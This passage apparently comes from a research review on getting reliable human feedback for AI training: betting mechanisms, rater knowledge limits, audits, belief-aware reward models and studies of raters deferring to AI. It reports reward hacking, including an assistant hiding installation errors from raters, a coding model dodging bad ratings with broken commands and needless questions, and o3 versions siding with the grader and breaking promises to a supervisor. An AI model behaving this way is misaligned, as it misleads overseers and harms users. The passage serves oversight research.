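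Their own method offers slightly less of that protection and takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences. Suppose five labellers want caution weighted at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 20, the average rises from 3 to 6, but the median stays at 3. The method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the number of labellers and the amount of data increase, provided that the system's features can be raised or lowered independently.

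Betting addresses a different problem. The labellers here learn their preferences without effort, and the method gives nobody a reason to find out what they want. It also uses no payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. Conversely, a vote between two options is already safe from this kind of lying if voters know their own preferences, since voting against the option they prefer can only hurt them, though whoever chooses the two options can still influence the result.

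In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) extend voting to a whole AI system. They prove that people cannot gain by lying if each choice the system faces is put to a separate vote, as long as their preferences are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Each vote counts only which option a person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. People also cannot gain by lying if the system follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Both results assume that people know what they prefer.

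### Who knows what is good for the rater

Camara and colleagues require each rater to be the "authority" on their own value. Other people may know more than the rater at the start, but nobody may have information about the rater's value that the rater cannot get. The question "Do I want my assistant to ask before it edits my files?" fits this requirement well, because a user can try both versions and find out which they prefer.

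The question "Is this proof correct?" does not fit, because a specialist on the panel can find a gap in the argument that an untrained reader would miss however long they looked. Whether an assistant should answer questions about ibuprofen or send users to a pharmacist is a mixed case. Users can discover whether they dislike being sent to a pharmacist, but whether the assistant's answers are safe for them depends on pharmacology, and a pharmacist on the panel knows more about that than they can learn in an afternoon.

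When raters are not the authority, the bet no longer ensures sincere votes. Even after raters have learned all they can, other people's votes may contain information about what is good for them, so a tie could again give them a reason to vote against their best guess.

A panel of users can also miss harm to others. Suppose an assistant writes more aggressive negotiating emails, which is worth $2 to each user and costs each recipient $5. Perfectly informed users would vote for it unanimously. A panel drawn equally from users and recipients would split evenly in a vote, but their average valuation would be a loss of $1.50 per person. Widening the panel therefore helps if the people affected can be found and can work out how the behaviour affects them. A recipient who never learns that an AI wrote the email may not know there is anything to object to.

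### What an hour or a week can teach

The theory allows learning to take any finite amount of effort. Camara and colleagues imagine a consumer spending a week testing GPT-5. Paying 100 raters $30 an hour to do this for a 40-hour week would cost $120,000 for their time alone, and it would settle one question. Camara and colleagues also assume that looking into one thing never prevents a rater from looking into another. This assumption fails if a rater has time to test the assistant on coding or translation but not both. Wen and colleagues' raters faced a similar limit, because they had no time to read a whole passage.

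Raters can't observe a harm that hasn't happened yet, even with more money or time. A company could let them experience a behaviour for six months before they vote, but the company may have replaced the model by then.

Some raters may not have a settled preference to discover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, particularly about values. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since people can be consistently wrong. But if a rater's answer depends on the wording of the question, paying them to think harder may just produce a more elaborate answer to that wording.

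### Small panels, limited money and different beliefs

The theory's guarantees apply to panels that grow without limit, and Camara and colleagues leave small panels and tight budgets to future work. They point out that if the designer knew the raters' beliefs and costs, one fixed stake could replace the growing bets. A pilot study could provide rough estimates of those beliefs and costs, but a company that relied on them would lose the main advantage of a detail-free mechanism.

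The raters must also start from the same beliefs. Under a quadratic payment, the gain from learning is the stake times the variance of the rater's prediction, which measures how far the prediction is likely to move. A rater who is convinced that 80% of the panel will choose B, whatever they discover, gains nothing by investigating. People who have used AI systems for years could easily disagree with people who have barely tried one about how a panel will vote.

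Real people may respond to bets less than they would in theory. Danz and colleagues found that many participants gave false predictions even when honesty paid best. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a newer online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which two such payment methods did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believed.

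### An AI that changes in response to its ratings

In the market-research example, GPT-5 stays the same while consumers evaluate it. A model in training changes in whatever direction raises its score, so it can come to exploit raters' mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a kind of error that raters overlook and that makes an answer look better, adding 0.41 to its reward. Under the training objective described earlier, with β at 0.1, the odds of such outputs rise by a factor of about 58. If the outputs are otherwise equal, their share grows from 1% to 37%. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger optimisation raised the measured reward but lowered the true one.

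Signals from people who use the output can have the same problem. Cursor, an AI coding company, trains its Composer model on what users do, such as whether they keep its edits. In one round, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But according to daily.dev's summary, the model also learned during this kind of training to avoid bad ratings by issuing broken commands and by asking needless questions instead of making edits.

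Betting helps with errors that raters would notice if they looked harder, but it can't remove errors that survive careful study. Suppose an assistant's answer supports a false claim with a convincing summary of a medical study, and raters can't access the data that would expose it. After reading everything available, 90% of the panel prefers that answer. All the raters predict that about 90% will prefer it, and they collect nearly the full bonus. A rater who obtains the data can vote for the other answer, but their best prediction is still about 90%, so they earn nothing extra for the discovery. Training then favours errors like this one, because the panel has penalised the ones it could find.

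Even accurate ratings may not produce a model that behaves well for the right reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models follow the preferences of their grader, the process that scores their outputs, over those of users. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite style, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

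Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
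|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so the late version was usually honest when only the grader wanted honesty and usually dishonest when only the leadership did. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style also rose, from 33 to 86 percentage points, after Redwood Research had trained it in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests.

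The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader rather than a panel of people, and training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Still, Højmark and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the rise during training, and none accounted for it. *Physics of RL* reaches a compatible result in a toy model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

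A two-stage panel could improve what the grader rewards without changing the model's tendency to follow the grader. OpenAI's summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) adds that even under a perfect grader, a model could go wrong in situations where nobody is grading. Informed raters could not catch these failures, because they can only judge the behaviour they see.

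### An audit for about $190,000

Two-stage votes are too expensive for routine labelling, but a company could use a few of them to measure how much its routine ratings differ from informed ones. Nobody has run such an audit.

The company picks 12 behaviours that users can judge for themselves, such as whether the assistant criticises a plan it was only asked to tidy up. It builds two versions of each behaviour, recruits 150 users per behaviour, and randomly assigns them to three groups of 50.

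| Group | What each person does | Average pay | Cost for 12 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Compares sample outputs for ten minutes, then votes | $5 | $3,000 |
| Trial | Uses both versions for an hour, then votes | $30 | $18,000 |
| Betting | Can use both versions, predicts the group's vote, then votes | $282 | $169,200 |

Each group then uses its chosen version for three months. Because the vote affects only the participants' accounts, the company can set a higher chance of the random draw than it could for a decision that affects everyone. If that chance is 20%, each person in a group of 50 decides alone in one of every 250 votes on average. With $20 at stake, a dishonest vote then costs them at least 8 cents on average.

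The bet uses the same quadratic payment as before, with a stake of $300. This stake suits a behaviour on which informed users would mostly agree, but nobody knows which way, so that either 90% or 10% of them would prefer version A, with equal chances. If the others are informed, learning one's own preference moves the best prediction from 50% to either 82% or 18%. That raises average pay by 0.32² × $300, or about $31, which just covers an hour's work.

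If the possible shares were 70% and 40% instead, the stake would have to be nearly $15,000 per person. The company can't be sure in advance which case it faces, which is one reason to include the trial group. The software can record whether people used both versions, so the company can pay them directly for the hour. Betting gives them another reason to think about what they saw. If the two groups vote alike across the 12 behaviours, the company can drop the bets next time and save most of the money.

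The quick group lets the company separate two reasons why labellers and informed users might differ. Suppose labellers favoured version A in 65% of their existing comparisons, the quick group in 60% and the betting group in 35%. Of the 30-point gap between labellers and the betting group, 5 points would come from the difference between labellers and users, and 25 from users learning more. With groups of 50, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 20 points, so the company can detect only large gaps from a single behaviour. Averaging over 12 behaviours reduces the margin to about 6 points. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel out, so the company should state beforehand which version it expects less informed raters to favour, such as the longer or more flattering one, and measure the gaps in that direction.

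Cai and Li's formula can help interpret the result. Suppose 70% of informed users prefer B. If labellers chose B 55% of the time, the formula gives an attentiveness of 0.25, so random carelessness could explain the gap, and a larger sample of ratings would still show a majority for B. If they chose B only 40% of the time, attentiveness would have to be −0.5, which is impossible. Either the labellers share an error or they want something different from users, and collecting more of their ratings would not help.

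The company should keep some of the audited behaviours out of training. Otherwise the model learns to do well on those behaviours specifically, and its results on them no longer indicate how it does on the rest. The company also needs to repeat the audit on each substantially retrained model, and to include ordinary conversations that give the model no sign that anyone is grading it.

### Harm that an average hides

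Suppose a behaviour is worth $2 each to 98% of users and costs the other 2% $50 each. The average user gains 96 cents, and an informed panel would approve the behaviour by a large majority. A panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including nobody who is harmed. If the harm affects one user in 1,000, that chance is 95%. The audit above is therefore a poor way to look for rare harms. Incident reports and tests aimed at the people most at risk are better suited to finding them.

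Larger groups can also lose. Suppose version A is worth $4 each to 60% of users and costs the other 40% $3 each, while version B is worth $1 to everyone. A has the higher average benefit, $1.20 against $1. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the average benefit subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. If the limit is $1, the best policy in this example uses A in half of all cases and B in the rest. Each person in the minority then loses $1 on average, and the average benefit across all users is $1.10.

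To apply that limit, the company has to know how much each group stands to lose, and the average for the whole population doesn't show this. It can run a separate two-stage panel for each group it can identify in advance, such as people who take regular medication, because the mechanism works for a group's average too. With 50 people and the same bets, each extra panel would cost about $14,000 per behaviour. Separate panels don't help when the people who would object have nothing in common that the company can see beforehand.

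## Using judgements from raters who understand only part

A two-stage panel needs raters who can learn their own value, and the bets give them a reason to do so. Many raters of AI outputs never learn it, because they see only part of what the system did or know only part of the subject. A designer can still use their judgements by allowing for what they missed, or by asking only about the part they know. The designer can also give raters more information as they work, often with another AI's help, but raters may then simply believe the AI.

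### An error missing from the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and if the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried to install the software.

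Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user also has to find out what went wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0. A trusting rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, so they score the log at −0.6.

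| What the assistant does | Average score from the rater | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 2.7 | 0 |
| Does nothing | −0.6 | 0 |

Training on these scores favours hiding errors. The open installation would score higher only if the rater thought that more than five in six silent logs meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system scores higher by making raters overestimate its results. Too much suspicion causes a different fault, which they call overjustification. If raters assume that a silent log means nothing happened, the assistant can score better by printing long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a system that is worse than the best one but scores higher, it must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best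 one, provided that the same events always produce the same log.

### Scoring what the rater thinks happened

An ordinary reward model attaches the rater's score to what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching it to what the rater believes the AI did. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching the video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. Their praise was evidence that they valued grasping, but it rewarded the system for hovering.

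The model describes each output by a list of features. Let λᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and wᵢ how much the rater values it. Then

rater's score = Σᵢ εᵢwᵢ

real value = Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ.

The designer knows the scores and, by assumption, both sets of feature strengths. If there are enough scores, the designer can solve the first equation for the weights w and put them into the second.

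Lang and Forré illustrate this with a rater who judges programs by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the rater gives these scores.

| Program | What the rater believes it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | −2 |
| 2 | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | −1 |
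| 5 | Validity 1 | 4 |

Program 5 has the same vulnerability as program 1, but the rater missed it. The designer can infer from program 5's score that validity is worth 4 to the rater, and then from program 1's score that a vulnerability is worth −6. The designer can therefore calculate that program 5's real value is 4 − 6 = −2, even though the rater misjudged it.

This would not work without program 1, because nothing else makes the rater think about vulnerabilities. Any weight on vulnerabilities would then fit the scores, including a large positive one, and a system trained with that weight would learn to add security holes.

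The general condition for recovering the rater's goal is that any change in the weights that leaves every score the same also leaves every real value the same. This holds if the real feature list of every possible output is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the rater believes they have seen. In practice, raters have to notice each kind of fault sometimes, but not always. Prior knowledge can also supply missing information. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the designer can work out how much a child values four features from the child's reactions to three stories, because the designer already knows that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

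The installation example does not meet the condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only an average value for the two cases can be inferred from the rater's scores. Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four simulated versions of their software tasks. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The belief-aware training found it in three versions, but in the fourth the assistant still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the goal ambiguous there too.

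The hardest part is finding out what raters believe. If the designer wrongly assumes that the rater saw the vulnerability in program 5, two programs that seem identical to the designer have scores of 4 and −2. The best-fitting weight on a vulnerability is then −3, half of what it should be. Lang and colleagues prove that if the goal is recoverable, small errors about raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal, but wrongly assuming that a rater saw a vulnerability is not a small error.

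Lang and Forré suggest using two AI models so that nobody has to write the beliefs down. One is a capable model that reads the full output. The other stands in for the rater, and is either a model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator or an earlier, weaker version of the capable model. The designer fits a simple scoring layer to predict the raters' scores from the stand-in's internal representations, then attaches that layer to the capable model.

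This requires the stand-in to have the rater's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this assumption the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it. An early version of a model might well spot a vulnerability that a rater would miss and overlook a practical problem that any user would notice.

### Ruling out one answer

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI answers multiple-choice questions correctly, even if no single person could answer them.

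Let each question have K options, one of them correct, and let A be the AI's accuracy. For each question, the designer learns that one particular option is wrong, and every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the AI is right, its answer is never ruled out. If it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that the specialist has ruled it out. The rate r at which specialists rule out the AI's answer is therefore

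r = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

With five options and a rate of 5%, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%.

To make every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out, the designer assigns one specialist to each option, picks a specialist at random for each question, and asks whether their option is the answer. A "no" rules that option out, while a "yes", which happens for about one question in K, gives the full answer. The choice must be random because specialists who chose what to rule out might pick absurd options that the AI never chooses, and the formula would then give an accuracy of 100%.

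Specialists don't have to see the AI's answer, so a persuasive one can't mislead them. But the formula multiplies their mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on five-option questions, and specialists reject the correct option 10% of the time when asked about it. Then the rate r rises from 5% to 6.8%, and the estimated accuracy falls to about 73%.

Ruling out one option also conveys less than giving the answer. To match the precision of n full answers, the designer needs

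n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

rulings. With five options and 80% accuracy, 475 rulings are as good as 100 answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks and on two tasks that resemble specialist work: sorting medical abstracts by disease and Japanese financial reports by industry. In those two tasks, there were K − 1 rulings for every full answer. The combined estimate below gives more weight to the more precise source.

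| Task | From full answers | From rulings alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (±1.0) | 68.8% (±1.1) | 69.7% (±0.7) |
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% (±7.1) | 10.8% (±16.5) | 18.0% (±6.5) |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% (±2.9) | 26.6% (±5.9) | 22.6% (±2.6) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. Rulings made the medical estimate more precise but added little precision for the financial reports, which had 16 possible industries.

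The researchers also used the rulings to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents. The chosen designs did better than several hand-made ones on three benchmarks. This shows that the rulings are a useful signal, but not how much a designer loses by working without full answers.

The researchers generated every ruling in these experiments from a known answer instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the formula but don't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. The method estimates a system's overall accuracy, not whether a particular answer is right. It also needs a fixed list of options with one correct answer, though some open-ended questions can be put into that form. For instance, when a large service fails, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether that part caused the failure.

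### Buying facts about facts

A rater could buy a fact they lack, but they can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, avoids this problem by having a language model inspect the facts on offer and decide which to buy for its user. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) points out that even a buyer who has inspected a fact may not know what else bears on it.

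In their example, a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance. One claim raises this to 40%, but the claim with added context raises it only to 20%. The forecaster is paid for accuracy under a logarithmic scoring rule, and estimates that the claim alone improves their expected score by 0.31 and the claim with its context by 0.04. A seller who knows both and is paid according to the forecaster's estimate will therefore leave out the context. Similarly, "ibuprofen is safe for most adults" seems more useful without the warning about lisinopril.

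Their recursive inspection protocol lets the buyer look for the missing context:

1. The buyer posts a decision, such as which answer to trust, and sellers offer facts at stated prices.
2. A language model inspects the offers. Before buying, it posts the choice between them as a new question, and sellers offer facts that bear on that choice.
3. This repeats to a fixed depth.
4. The model decides what to buy, starting at the deepest level and working back. At each level it can use everything it has already bought.
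5. The buyer makes the original decision with all the purchased facts.

Buyers can make worse decisions if they discard information after using it to choose what other information to buy. Suppose someone is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. In the first round they can buy the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and in the second they can buy the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the second-round fact only to choose among the first-round ones and then discard it, they will avoid legumes and eat rice, even though keeping it would have led them to choose boiled legumes, the best option.

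Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know the offers can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases each decision only on purchased facts. The proof assumes that the buyer updates their beliefs perfectly.

Training an AI requires a different version, because the AI has to generate the information, which can be expensive. Here, copies of the same AI take turns to add information or pass. After each turn, the rater notes what they would now decide. When nobody has anything to add, the rater uses everything they have heard to calculate

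reward for a turn = value of the decision after it − value of the decision before it − cost of the information.

A misleading argument should then get a negative reward, because a later copy of the AI can gain reward by correcting it. The aim is to move the rater's judgement towards the one they would make if they knew everything the AI knows.

The scheme can fail when a true claim takes a lot of effort to defend. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, the rater has to choose between A and B, and B is better.

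| What the rater has heard | Apparent value of A | Apparent value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| An argument for B | 0 | 1 |
| The argument and a rebuttal | 1 | 0 |
| The argument, the rebuttal and a defence | 0 | 1 |

Making the argument or the rebuttal subtracts almost nothing from a copy's reward, but making the defence subtracts 100. If the first copy makes the argument, the second earns 1 by rebutting it. A third could restore the right decision by making the defence, but it would earn 1 − 100 = −99, so it passes. The first copy would then receive −1, because the rater would believe that its argument had changed a good decision into a bad one. To avoid this, the first copy makes no argument, and the rater chooses A.

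The rater loses only 1 here, but the truth would still go undefended if the right decision were worth 90, because the defence would cost more than it earned. An AI might likewise keep quiet about a correct result if a one-line objection to it sounds fatal and a specialist would need a week to read the reply. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the truth, but have not proved it. They have built a working server for the market, but have not tested whether either version improves people's judgements.

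### What an AI assistant should show

In fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues found that people were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. They then tested whether the AI could still help people check those sentences.

Nine groups of raters each saw a different part of the AI's work, and a tenth worked without help. The groups averaged about 72 people. Only one group was clearly more accurate on these sentences than the group without help. It saw the AI's search results and the passages the AI had quoted as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this group was correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the group without help. When the verdict was wrong, this group was correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

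Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, avoided the harm but gave no clear benefit.

In a follow-up with 264 raters, a majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of these sentences. Using their verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the whole set, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and raters were getting better with practice, which may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and combining their majority verdicts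 with the AI's gave 90.3%.

By that later round, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A company that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore end up with one that makes its experienced raters less accurate.

### Catching planted errors

People with relevant expertise may be better at resisting a wrong verdict. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored every video alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted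 errors.

For the 26 planted errors in the analysis, experts disagreed with the altered score 44% of the time, compared with 10% for the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Given one planted error and one correct score, an expert would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time.

These rates would leave a lot of errors in ordinary use. Suppose an AI makes 100 judgements and ten are wrong. An expert would flag about four of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. The expert would therefore miss six errors, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The experiment may also overstate how often experts catch errors, because the researchers kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself.

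On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When the references were based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from scoring them a second time.

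The AI did find at least one mistake that everyone had missed. A biology video placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, though one admitted not knowing enough to judge it.

The experts revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was correct and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement with the AI as a reason for further review. Most of that disagreement would not show up in the revised scores alone.

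### When raters defer to the AI

Raters who don't know the subject have less reason to hold on to their own view. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

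In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a GPT-3.5 model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had simply given the right answer this time. In 40, the person had led it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. They warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

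Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference. This is weak evidence about the effect of paying for correct answers, because the bonus depended on the accuracy of an AI that imitated their questioning, not on their own answers. They would earn it only if the AI became at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody earned it.

The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, and showed them GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4.

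Doing the research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who starts with the AI's explanation may search for its terms and find sources that seem to confirm it. But only a baseline group of ten did the same research without first seeing an answer, so the study can't show how much of the added confidence came from bias.

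Both studies asked people for their own view before showing them the AI's, as Dong and colleagues did with their experts. Committing to a view first was evidently not enough to stop people without specialist knowledge from deferring to the AI.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than people or the AI did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. They think some of the original success came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the AI.

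Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, without the person evaluating anything the AI says. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the combined accuracy is 96%, only one point higher than the AI's alone. The person adds nothing on questions they can't answer themselves, which are where a designer most needs a check on the AI.

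A bonus for correct answers doesn't remove the temptation to defer to the AI. Freelancers in the second wave of the study could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have averaged $11.25 per question, about the same as participants who did the research themselves and were right 74% or 75% of the time.
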